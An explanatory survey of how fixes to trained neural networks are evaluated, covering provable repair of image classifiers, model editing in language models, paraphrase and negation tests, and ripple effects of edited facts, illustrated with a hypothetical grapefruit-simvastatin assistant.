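# Measuring the Side Effects and Generalization of Fixes to Neural Networks

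## What counts as fixing a flaw in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks label photographs, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and, in the form of large language models, hold conversations and write software. All of them make mistakes, and people discover many of these only after the network is in use. Engineers can then change the finished network in several ways. It is hard to tell whether a change has worked, because it can correct the reported mistake but miss similar ones, or damage something the network used to do well. Researchers have studied this problem in separate fields, including provable repair, model editing and unlearning, each with its own tests and terminology.

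### Weights, activity and flaws

A neural network consists of layers of small processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called its weight. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes how a network turns an input into an output. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In many networks, this function turns negative sums into zero. The result goes to the next layer, and the numbers in the last layer are the network's output. The numbers computed along the way are the network's internal activity, which varies with the input, while the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

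Training sets the network's weights. When the network gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the result, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training a large language model alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Repeating that to correct one wrong answer would be impractical.

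Changing a few weights by hand is also difficult, because a weight rarely affects the output for only one input. In a toy network with one input, three hidden units and one output, Sotoudeh and Thakur raise a single weight from 1 to 2. The output changes for inputs between 1 and 2, as one might want, but it also changes for inputs between 0.5 and 1. Someone who wanted a different output at 1.5 has therefore changed the output at 0.75 as well. Fixes to networks with billions of weights have side effects for the same reason.

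A flaw is a repeatable pattern of wrong or unwanted behaviour in a trained model. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 adjustable numbers. Its accuracy is 93.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but only 18% on a collection of natural photographs that such classifiers tend to get wrong. It labels one photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

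The pattern has to occur in the model being fixed. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a prompt gets a language model to give harmful help, to use in testing repairs. They gave some 15,300 prompts from published test sets to eight models, with random variation in the answers switched off so that a failure would recur. An automatic filter classed only 6,380 of the 122,512 answers as both unsafe and responsive to the request, and the team kept 400 after ranking and checking them by hand. Most of the published prompts therefore exposed no flaw in the model that received them, and there is nothing to repair when a model already refuses a prompt.

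### Ways of changing a trained model

A fix is any change to a trained model, or to the way it runs, that is meant to correct a flaw. Here f is the model before the fix and f′ is the model after it, so f(x) and f′(x) are the old and new answers to the same input x.

The most thorough option is to add corrected examples to the original training data and retrain the network from scratch. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that this takes days or weeks even for a small network like SqueezeNet, that the original data may be private or lost, and that the new network can differ from the old one in arbitrary ways, including new bugs. Fine-tuning takes less computation because it starts from the trained weights and continues training on a small set of new examples. However, the network can forget what it learned from the original data, since the small set does not reinforce it.

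Model editing has a narrower target, a specific fact or behaviour, and changes a small, chosen part of the weights. Some methods locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and rewrite them; others train a second network to predict the necessary change. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares both kinds and also applies the term "model editing" to methods that leave the original weights unchanged. One of these, SERAC (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*), stores a list of corrections. A small classifier determines whether a new question concerns any of them. If it does, a separate model answers; otherwise, the original model does.

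Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. It adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a layer's activity, or subtracts or rescales such a pattern. Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods for making models refuse harmful requests. The simplest pushes the activity towards refusal on every prompt, and the other three are designed, in different ways, to leave harmless prompts unaffected.

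Unlike the other fixes, unlearning aims to remove specified knowledge or abilities, such as a private person's details, by training or editing the model. There may be no correct answer to replace the old one, and the natural comparison is with a model that never learned the material.

### A wrong answer about grapefruit

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the criteria. A company's health assistant, built on a language model, wrongly tells patients that grapefruit is safe to eat with simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The developers collect fifty conversations that contain the mistake and use them to make a fix.

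The assistant is fictitious, but the pharmacology is real. LeWine, in *Do I need to avoid grapefruit if I am on a statin?*, explains that substances in grapefruit block CYP3A4, an intestinal enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so more of the drug reaches the blood and the risk of muscle damage rises. The review *Hazardous Interactions Between Food, Herbs, and Drugs* describes a trial in which drinking grapefruit juice for three days raised ten healthy volunteers' total exposure to a dose of simvastatin 3.6-fold. Pravastatin, another statin, does not interact with grapefruit in this way. Britain's National Health Service advises patients on simvastatin to avoid grapefruit juice (*About simvastatin*) but says those on pravastatin can eat as normal (*Pravastatin*).

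### Five groups of inputs

The fifty conversations are the repair set, the examples of the flaw that the developers used to make the fix. Testing f′ on the repair set shows whether the fix worked on those examples.

Patients will not repeat the conversations in the repair set word for word. The intended scope of a fix is the set of all inputs on which behaviour ought to change, including inputs not used to make the fix. Here, besides the repair set, it includes every other way of asking the question, such as with a spelling mistake, in Portuguese, using a brand name for the drug, or halfway through a chat about breakfast. These inputs show whether the correction in f′ applies generally or only to the fifty conversations in the repair set.

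Other inputs don't contain the question but still need a new answer as a consequence of the fix. For example, if a user asks for a weekly meal plan for a patient on simvastatin, the old model f might include grapefruit, and f′ should not. Mitchell and colleagues count such cases as part of the scope of an edit. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, they expect a new answer to the question of which country he is prime minister of. Strictly speaking they are right, since the correct behaviour has changed there too. But consequences are worth counting separately, because a model can handle every rewording of a fact and fail to draw an inference from it.

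Near neighbours, by contrast, test whether a fix wrongly changes behaviour on inputs that only resemble the flaw in wording or structure. "Can I eat grapefruit with pravastatin?" differs from the flawed question by one word and has the opposite answer. "How much vitamin C is in a grapefruit?" is another near neighbour. Mitchell and colleagues call these hard out-of-scope inputs. In one of their examples, the edit changes the model's answer about the class of a naval vessel, the USS Lawrence, and the near neighbour is the identically worded question about the USS Sumner.

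The tester also checks whether the fix has damaged any of the assistant's unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, translation or advice on a sprained ankle. A fix causes collateral damage when it breaks correct behaviour outside its scope, whether or not that behaviour is closely related to the flaw.

Someone has to decide where the boundaries between these groups lie. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and they specify it through examples instead of a rule. Suppose the assistant calls grapefruit safe with atorvastatin, a third drug in the family. CYP3A4 breaks down atorvastatin too, but LeWine considers an occasional grapefruit probably acceptable with a low dose. A developer who counts the assistant's answer as the same flaw will mark f′ down for leaving it unchanged, while one who doesn't will mark f′ down for changing it. It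 is sensible to settle the question before making the fix, when nobody yet knows which choice would make the result look better.

### Two vocabularies for the same tests

Provable repair methods come with a mathematical guarantee that f′ is correct on the whole repair set. Much of this research concerns image classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur require f′ to handle every input in the repair set correctly (efficacy), to handle similar inputs correctly (generalization), and to behave like f on dissimilar inputs (locality). They also require the repair process to finish in reasonable time on networks of realistic size (efficiency).

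Two later works from the same laboratory, by Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, and by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, put low drawdown in the place of locality. Drawdown is the accuracy that a network loses on a set D of inputs representing what it already knew. The measure of generalization uses a set G of inputs that resemble the repair set but do not overlap with it:

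drawdown = accuracy(f, D) − accuracy(f′, D)

generalization = accuracy(f′, G) − accuracy(f, G)

Generalization in this sense is the gain in accuracy on G. If f was right on 20% of G and f′ is right on 50%, the formula gives 30 points, whereas accuracy after the fix is 50%. Anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which of the two each paper reports.

Model editing has its own criteria. Yao and colleagues define reliability as accuracy on the edited example, generalization as accuracy on equivalent inputs such as rephrasings, and locality as the share of unrelated inputs on which f′ gives the same answer as f. They add portability, which tests whether an edit carries over to related content. In an example from the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a model edited to change who is president of the USA should also correctly name the president's party.

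| Inputs | What they test | Provable repair | Model editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | Did the fix take hold? | Efficacy | Reliability |
| Rest of the intended scope | Does it cover new cases? | Generalization | Generalization |
| Consequences | Do related answers follow? | No separate term | Portability |
| Near neighbours | Does it spare look-alikes? | No separate term | Locality, on hard out-of-scope inputs |
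| Everything else | Are other abilities intact? | Low drawdown, or locality | Locality |

Drawdown and locality are less similar than they appear in the table, because drawdown compares accuracy and locality compares answers. Suppose that, on 10,000 unrelated questions, a fix breaks 200 correct answers and happens to correct 200 wrong ones. The corrections offset the new errors, so drawdown is zero and the damage doesn't show. Locality is 96% because it counts all 400 changed answers as harm, including the 200 corrections.

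Near neighbours fit awkwardly into both lists. Sotoudeh and Thakur ask for correction on similar inputs and unchanged behaviour on dissimilar ones, which leaves open what should happen to a similar input that the network already handled correctly. Locality tests in model editing could cover this case, but only if testers choose questions closely related to the edit, and they often choose distant ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an example from their test set in which the edit concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern and the locality question asks when a clock tower in London was built. They acknowledge that such tests are too limited to capture the full side effects of an edit.

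The basic definition of an edit handles consequences poorly. Yao and colleagues define f′(x) as the new answer if x is in scope and f(x) if it is not. This definition suits rewordings, which all share one answer, but it cannot describe the meal plan, where the right response is a week of menus, not a sentence about grapefruit.

### Why success on the repair set proves little

Efficacy is the easiest criterion to satisfy. A program can score 100% on it by putting a lookup table in front of f and leaving f unchanged. When an input exactly matches one of the fifty conversations, the program returns a stored correct answer, and otherwise it runs f. Tao and colleagues built such a table as a baseline for their experiments on handwritten digits. It took under a second to build and fully met the repair specification, with 0% drawdown and 0% generalization. A fix can therefore have perfect efficacy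 and cause no collateral damage without helping the next patient.

By contrast, if the testers count any reply that does not call grapefruit safe as a success, a model that refuses everything passes on all fifty conversations and on every rewording of them. But it fails on every input outside the scope.

Few developers would ship either of these fixes, but milder versions are tempting. Suppose the company makes its assistant refuse every question that contains the word "grapefruit". This is a surface fix, because it responds to the wording of the flaw and leaves the mistake about the drug in place. The fifty conversations and most rewordings of them now end in refusals, but a patient who writes in Spanish, where the fruit is "pomelo" or "toronja", still gets the old answer. The request for a meal plan does not contain the word, so the assistant still includes grapefruit in the plan. A pravastatin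 patient gets a refusal when the correct answer is yes. The assistant's arithmetic is unchanged. A tester who looked only at the repair set and a general exam would approve this fix. Canesse and colleagues warn of much the same outcome with safety patches for real language models.

### Durability and hidden flaws

All of these tests measure the outward behavior of f′ at one moment. But developers keep training their models after release, often by repeated fine-tuning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Suppose the assistant gets its grapefruit fix in March and is trained further in June to get better at booking appointments. The June model is neither f nor f′, and it may give the old answer again even though nobody trained it to. Persistence is the degree to which a fix survives such later training. To measure it, somebody has to carry out the further training and then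 repeat the March tests.

Correct answers also don't show whether a fix removed the mechanism that produced the wrong ones or only suppressed it, as the grapefruit filter does. Removing the mechanism leaves a model like one that never had the flaw, but a model with a suppressed mechanism can give identical answers on any finite list of questions. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether brief retraining brings back the old answer faster than a model that never had the flaw would learn it.

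## Whether a fix covers reworded and unfamiliar cases

Even if the grapefruit fix passes on all fifty conversations, the developers don't know how well it will work for next week's patients, whose questions will differ a little or a lot from the repair set. Testers can measure this with four kinds of test, each further from the repair set than the last. The first repeats a question from the repair set but lets the model answer as it would for a real user. The second rewords the question. The third puts the same content into another task, such as a true-or-false quiz. The fourth changes the kind of input, such as giving foggy images to a classifier that reads clear ones. Many published fixes work much less well even in the first test, where the question is unchanged.

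### The same question in ordinary use

Yang and colleagues assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public collections, including one of real Google searches. They put the questions to three language models of 7 or 8 billion weights and kept the ones each model got wrong, more than 10,000 per model. They then used six editing methods to correct the wrong answers one at a time, restoring the original model before each edit. ROME and MEMIT locate a fact and rewrite it, MEND uses a second network to predict the change, FT-M fine-tunes on the target answer, and GRACE and WISE store corrections in add-on modules.

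After each edit, one study asked the model the same question again. By the usual scoring in model-editing research, about 96% of the edits worked. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer as it would for a user, the six editing methods averaged 38.5%, and the average over all three models was almost the same. The study's new questions explain little of this drop, because the same change of scoring also lowered the average on two older test sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

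Most of the gap comes from two features of the usual test, teacher forcing and truncation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose an edited model is asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola", with each name counted as one token. If the model starts with "Hans", in ordinary use it continues from "Hans", and the answer is wrong from there on.

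Under teacher forcing, the tester marks "Hans" as wrong, replaces it with "Horacio", and asks for the next token. Given the question and "Horacio", the model has a good chance of producing "Coppola". If it does, the edit scores 50% for an answer that no user would have received, because the usual score is the share of tokens that match the target. Teacher forcing is useful in training because it keeps early mistakes from piling up, but in a test it hides them.

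Truncation hides errors that come after the target answer. If the target has two tokens, the tester stops the model after two and ignores whatever would have followed. Yang and colleagues found that edited models often keep writing past the target. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated the name over and over. Another, whose target answer was "April 1st", wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Both answers pass if the tester cuts them to the length of the target.

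Both procedures give the model information about the correct answer that a user, such as a patient asking about grapefruit, couldn't provide. Teacher forcing supplies the answer's earlier words, and truncation supplies its length, which determines where the model stops.

Yang and colleagues also varied the parts of the test separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The figures are success rates in percent.

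| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add "Please answer the question" | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Stop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Give no credit for partly correct answers | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Stop truncating | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

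Adding a four-word instruction cuts GRACE's success rate by more than half. The other methods lose the most in a single step when truncation ends, but the size of that loss depends on the order of the steps. Without the instruction, ending truncation lowers FT-M's success rate from 100% to 20.2%, a loss of 80 points, compared with 22 in the table.

The 38.5% average may somewhat understate how well the edits work. GRACE, at 1.2%, and WISE, at 21.6%, pull it down, and the other four methods average 52%. The judge, a language model that marks each answer right or wrong, had instructions to fail any answer that repeats itself, so the Röntgen answer counts as a failure even though it gives the right name. Unedited models may also run on after a correct answer. Testing them on questions they get right would show how much of the last drop the edits caused. But the 96% is still too high, because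 ROME loses 20 points and MEMIT 26 before truncation is removed.

A company will also want to make more than one fix. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model in succession and then tested all the edits. Average success across the six methods fell to about 10%. FT-M had a success rate of 40.5% but also changed most answers to unrelated questions, while the other five methods averaged about 3%.

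To find out what was going wrong, the team used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch did well initially but declined sharply as others followed, so later edits were disrupting earlier ones. Later batches also did less well even when first tested. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but no arrangement of batches reached 30% with any method that allows batching.

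### Rewording the question

QAEdit includes one paraphrase of each question, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Under ordinary conditions, edits succeeded on 38.9% of the original questions and 35.1% of the paraphrases, averaged over the three models. Success fell by a similar amount on ZsRE, from 43.8% to 40.0%, but on CounterFact it fell from 55.7% to 28.3% with the same methods and models.

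Rewording the prompt hardly affects an edit's success rate on QAEdit but halves it on CounterFact. The paraphrases may not account for the whole difference, because the facts differ too. CounterFact's edits are deliberate falsehoods to which the model initially assigns low probability. Still, a generalization score measures performance on one collection of paraphrases, and another collection could give a very different score.

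GPT-4 wrote every paraphrase in QAEdit from a single instruction, which told it to keep the meaning, use a neutral tone, produce a "structured question" and avoid openings such as "Could you tell me". Yang and colleagues checked some of the paraphrases and judged them good. They probably are, but patients don't write in this neutral, structured way.

Ten thousand questions of this sort give a precise average for one style of writing. Suppose the grapefruit fix works on 95% of tidy, complete questions and on 40% of everything else. If half the patients write in the untidy way, the fix works for 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5% of them. A test written entirely by a generator that produces tidy questions will give a success rate of about 95%, however many questions it contains. A few hundred questions from several sources, including real patients, would give the developers more information. Interpreting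 a score on the harmful variants in PatchBench likewise requires knowing who or what wrote them.

A study of code-writing models provides a stronger test of rewording, because a computer can check the answers. Software libraries change, but a model keeps using the versions of their functions it saw in training. It may, for instance, pass an argument that a later release has removed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repaired this flaw in three models with a method called ASTRA. They used 1,330 programming tasks in Python or Rust. The repair set for each task contains one example, made up of a correct program and a prompt that explains the changed function and sets the task. The test prompt rewords the task and omits the explanation. The model has to write the whole program, and it succeeds only if the program passes every test.

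The unrepaired models succeeded on 20.1% of the tasks. ASTRA raised this to 66.7%, while STAR, the best of the three other methods, raised it to 48.4%. These figures may understate how often the repairs worked, since a program can use the new function correctly and still fail because of another error.

Gu and colleagues then retested a third of the tasks with a prompt unlike any used in the repairs, a short list of the goal and the required function. On these tasks, ASTRA's success rate rose from 64.7% to 70.9%. Its average gain over the best competing method was 22.0 points, compared with 17.4 under the original prompt. If the repairs had worked only for the wording of the repair example, the success rate should have fallen.

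But the new prompt also names the function the model has to use, so it is more than a paraphrase. This hint didn't help the unrepaired models, which did slightly worse than before. It might still help a repaired model, since the name could trigger what the repair changed. The gain was also uneven. On the model OxCoder-9B in Python, ASTRA's lead over the next-best method shrank from 3.9 points to 1.5. The test also used only one new phrasing, so it doesn't show whether the repair works across the varied and messy ways users write prompts.

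The study also gives some evidence of what makes a repair carry over. ASTRA fits each repair to four versions of the prompt at once, and success falls by 6.5 points when it uses only one. The correct token's lead on the repair example matters much more. At every step a model assigns a score to each possible token, and in these experiments it wrote the token with the highest score. ASTRA requires the correct token to lead its closest competitor by at least five units. When Gu and colleagues required a lead of only one unit, success fell by 31.4 points. They explain that a new prompt shifts the scores slightly, which is enough to erase a narrow lead.

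In a separate check, repairing a model's answer to one general programming problem slightly worsened its answers to others. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell by 0.1% and 2.0% in the two larger models and by 4.1% in the smallest. Each repair started from the original model, so these results don't show the effect of many successive repairs.

### Meaning against wording

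The paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" replaces "married" with "spouse" but keeps the name. If an edit has only taught the model to produce "Horacio Coppola" whenever "Grete Stern" appears, the model will still answer correctly. Passing a paraphrase test therefore doesn't show that the edit changed what the model has stored about her marriage.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that many edits are of this cruder kind. They studied locate-and-rewrite methods such as MEMIT. One of their examples is the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which the original model completes with "French" and the edit is meant to complete with "English". The method proceeds in three steps:

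1. It records the internal activity at the last token of the name, "Darrieux", as it enters a chosen layer. Call this k.
2. It searches for the activity m that, coming out of that layer, would make the model finish the sentence with "English".
3. It changes the layer's weights W by an amount Δ that makes (W + Δ)k as close as possible to m, while a second term in the calculation discourages changes to unrelated text.

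The model processes text from left to right, so k is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The third step raises the probability of "English" after the name, but nothing in it lowers that probability when the sentence calls for something else. Liu and colleagues compare this with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which adding a faint, meaningless pattern to a photo of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. In both cases, an algorithm looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and that change may have little to do with meaning.

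To test this, they added the word "not". They tried nine methods on two models and four data sets, making 2,000 edits per data set in batches of 100. Some edits taught the positive sentence and others taught its negation, and they tested both kinds of edit on both sentences. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the Multi-CounterFact data set. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the model completed the sentence with the edit's target, such as "English".

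| Edit | Test sentence ends in "is" | Test sentence ends in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| "… is not English" | 81.5 | 97.8 |

The target is the expected answer when the edit and the test agree, and the wrong one when they disagree. Liu and colleagues therefore define rectified efficacy as the first rate minus the second:

rectified efficacy = target rate when edit and test agree − target rate when they disagree

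For the positive edit, this is 98.2 − 69.4 = 28.8 points, whereas a conventional test would have measured only the 98.2%. The result would be zero if the model ignored "not" altogether, and 98.2 if it never gave the target in the wrong place. The average across all four pairings of an agreeing case with a disagreeing case is 22.6 points.

Liu and colleagues' figures vary widely across the four data sets, although they describe a collapse on all of them. On ZsRE, adding "not" to the test only lowers the rate at which the MEMIT-edited model gives the target answer from 95.5% to 87.0%, a worse result than on Multi-CounterFact. On Wiki-Counterfact, the rate falls from 77.5% to 6.2%, so the edited model nearly always responds to the negation. It still does badly on Wiki-Counterfact when the negation is in the edit instead of the test. After being taught that something is not the case, the model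 asserts it 43.6% of the time.

These results might show that the edits are shortcuts, or that the models handle negation poorly with or without edits. Liu and colleagues give no negation scores for unedited models, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The low rate on Wiki-Counterfact suggests that the models can respond to "not" in at least some sentences, but it doesn't show what happens in the others.

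A simple control would be to test the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a few thousand facts it already gets right, of the same types as the edited ones, with each prompt ending in "is not". If the model still gives the true answer in about 65% of cases, then the 69.4% mostly reflects how this model handles negation. If it does so in 5% of cases, the edits are the cause.

The tester should also check how often the unedited model finishes the Darrieux sentence with "English" after "is not". That ending is true of a French speaker, so a model could produce it without having absorbed the edit. The tester could also teach models the same facts through ordinary fine-tuning on varied text that includes negated sentences. If those models passed, it would be fair to blame the editing method.

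The shortcut explanation is plausible but unconfirmed until someone runs such controls. Whatever the cause, an edited model that outputs "English" after both "is" and "is not" has not acquired a usable fact.

### The same content in another task

A patient may ask what to avoid with simvastatin, or may ask the assistant to confirm that grapefruit is safe. The assistant should be able to answer both questions from the same knowledge, although the first answer contains the word "grapefruit" and the second may only be "no".

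Liu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by turning each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asking the edited model to reply "True" or "False". The model can no longer answer just by associating the name with "English". With MEMIT, success on Multi-CounterFact fell from 93.4% on sentence completion to 37.3% on the true-or-false version for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 98.2% to 64.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

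The accuracy calculation lowers the second figure because it excludes any statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, on the grounds that the edit hadn't changed the answer. Suppose there are 100 statements. The model calls 20 of them true both times, switches from false to true on 30, and calls the other 50 false both times. After the edit, it calls half the statements true, but the calculation gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of an edit, but it is less suitable for comparison with a completion score that has no such exclusion.

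The extra instructions in the true-or-false prompt may also account for some of the fall. But they are unlikely to explain a 56-point drop on their own, since Yang and colleagues found that a short instruction lowered MEMIT's score by about six points on a different model.

A bigger weakness is that every statement in the test agrees with an edit, so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score. This could explain an odd result for EMMET, a relative of MEMIT. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the MQuAKE data set, it scored only 38.2% on sentence completion but 74.1% on the true-or-false test. Adding false statements, such as "Darrieux's mother tongue is German", would show whether a model has only become more likely to answer "True".

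As with negation, a comparison with the unedited model is missing. Even before editing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may fail to confirm some facts that it can complete correctly, and that share needs to be subtracted before attributing failures to the edit. Even on the most generous reading, though, completing one sentence correctly is a poor guide to whether a model will use the fact in a different task, and drawing inferences from the new fact is harder still.

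### A different kind of input

Images can be changed by controlled amounts, and early work on provable repair used them. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a small network that correctly classified 96.5% of clear handwritten digits but only 19.5% of digits obscured by artificial fog.

Many units output zero when their input sum is negative, so changing a weight can alter both the values units pass on and which units are active. This interaction makes exact repair very slow. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first stays fixed and determines which units are active, while the second computes the output. Changing a single layer of the second copy changes the output in direct proportion, so linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find the smallest change to that layer that corrects the whole repair set, or prove that none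 exists.

The repair set for the foggy digits contained up to 100 pairs, each with a clear image and a foggy version of it. The repaired network was guaranteed to classify both images correctly, along with the infinitely many images with intermediate amounts of fog. Generalization was measured on 10,000 foggy images. Repairing the last layer with 100 pairs raised accuracy on these images from 19.5% to 65.5%, so the network still misread about a third of them despite the guarantee. Accuracy on clear digits dropped by 5.9 points.

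In one configuration, ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on foggy digits by 60.0 points, compared with 46.0 for the provable repair, and lowered accuracy on clear digits by only 3.2 points. But fine-tuning offered no guarantee about the intermediate images, and its results varied widely between settings. Another setting gained 37.7 points on foggy digits and lost 31.4 on clear ones, and with 50 pairs it failed to find a repair at all. A guarantee on the repair set is useful in itself, but it doesn't imply better performance on new cases.

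The same authors had more success with a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They repaired it on ten flat slices through the space of possible encounters, then tested it on 5,466 other situations in which the original network broke the same precisely defined safety rule. The repaired network handled 5,176 of them correctly, or 94.7%. They did not measure generalization for their misclassified natural photographs, such as the squirrel labelled as a sea lion, because the photographs had no common feature for a repair to pick up. Measuring generalization requires some idea of what the cases in the intended scope have in common.

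ProRepair, the method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changes the early layers of a network, which extract features from an image. It leaves the last few layers, which turn those features into a label, unchanged. Earlier provable methods mostly repair those last layers. For each faulty image, ProRepair first finds a small box of feature values that the last layers are certain to label correctly. It then adjusts the early layers until the image's features fall inside that box.

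One experiment compared ProRepair with three earlier methods on 15 versions of a collection of handwritten digit images, 14 with distortions such as fog, blur or stripes and one unaltered. Each repair used 100 images that the network had misread, and each test used 9,000 others. On the network in this table, all four methods corrected every image in the repair set, but their accuracy on the other images differed widely. The figures are percentages of images read correctly.

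| Method | Foggy digits not in the repair set | Average over all 15 versions | Clear digits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 23.2 | 75.3 | 96.3 |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's method | 30.0 | 76.7 | 93.8 |
| Tao and colleagues' method | 56.2 | 80.3 | 93.4 |
| REASSURE | 23.2 | 75.4 | 96.3 |
| ProRepair | 81.9 | 88.1 | 95.6 |

REASSURE builds a separate patch for each faulty image. Ma and colleagues liken it to a lookup table, and its scores are consistent with that. The average over all 15 versions understates how much the methods differ, because the original network already reads many of the distorted digits well. It starts at 94.2% on images with dotted lines, which leaves little to repair. The fog results are more informative, but the 30.0% for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can't be compared directly with the 65.5% in their own experiment, which used a different network and repaired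 whole ranges of fog.

When Ma and colleagues aimed for a single point in feature space instead of a box, the repaired networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images but generalized less well. Larger boxes helped up to a point, but very large ones did slightly worse. As with ASTRA, repairs generalized better when they had to succeed on the repair examples by some margin.

Generalization also depends heavily on the flaw. Ma and colleagues used ProRepair on image classifiers with backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants during training so that any image containing one gets the attacker's chosen label. In the main experiments, repairing each network with 50 affected images always raised accuracy on those images to 100%. On other images with the same pattern, accuracy after repair ranged from 29% to 98%. It was highest for a small white square in the corner of road-sign images and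 lowest for random noise blended over whole pictures in a collection with 100 categories, where the network was less accurate even on clean images before repair.

All of these image tests use new images with the same kind of problem that the network was repaired on. Ma and colleagues repair a network on foggy digits and test it on other foggy digits, then do the same for stripes, starting again from the original network. These tests show whether a fix works on images that weren't used to make it, but not whether it helps with a distortion missing from the repair set. Ma and colleagues' data could be used to test this by repairing a network on one distortion and measuring its accuracy on the other thirteen.

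## Whether related knowledge changes as it should

When developers correct one fact in a language model, the answers that depended on the old fact must change too. For example, the simvastatin patient's meal plan should no longer include grapefruit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). An edit replaces the object or adds another one. The paper defines the edit's ripple effect as all the other facts that the model must add, change or drop to match the world after the edit.

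The number of related facts that should change varies widely between edits. Moving Rome from Italy to France also changes the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and much else, while giving the musician Prince another sibling affects little beyond his family.

### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues use the Prince example to explain six criteria. The edit falsely adds a person named Nicholas Carminowe to Prince's siblings.

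| Criterion | Example question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Now Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Nicholas |
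| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Nicholas? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

Both kinds of compositionality take two steps, or hops. In Compositionality I, the model starts with the edited fact and then recalls something about the new sibling. In Compositionality II, the edited fact comes second, because the model must first get from the record label to Prince.

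Only four of the criteria test whether the model gives a new answer where it should, and one of these, subject aliasing, is little more than a paraphrase test. The other two, preservation and relation specificity, test whether the edit changed closely related facts that should have stayed the same.

### What RippleEdits found

The resulting test set, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits. Half are recent additions to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and half are falsehoods about random or popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues wrote sentence templates and logical rules for 54 relations, and a program used them to generate roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit.

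They tried ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. A much simpler method did best. It leaves the weights unchanged and puts "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, before each question. It beat ROME by an average of 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA and by more than 10 on the larger GPT-NeoX.

The averages also overstate how well the editing methods do on most criteria. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6% for popular subjects, but that includes perfect scores on subject aliasing and preservation. It averaged only 24% on the other four criteria, and its score on logical generalization was 6.7%.

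Copying inflates the scores further. The correct answer to the Paisley Park question is the name that the edit added, so a model can succeed by repeating it. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) separated such questions from the rest. In its selection from RippleEdits, the answer appears word for word in the edit for 1,373 of the 2,959 questions that need a new answer. Fine-tuning all the weights of a small Llama model on the new fact raised its score on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered its score on the others from 9.2% to 7.8%.

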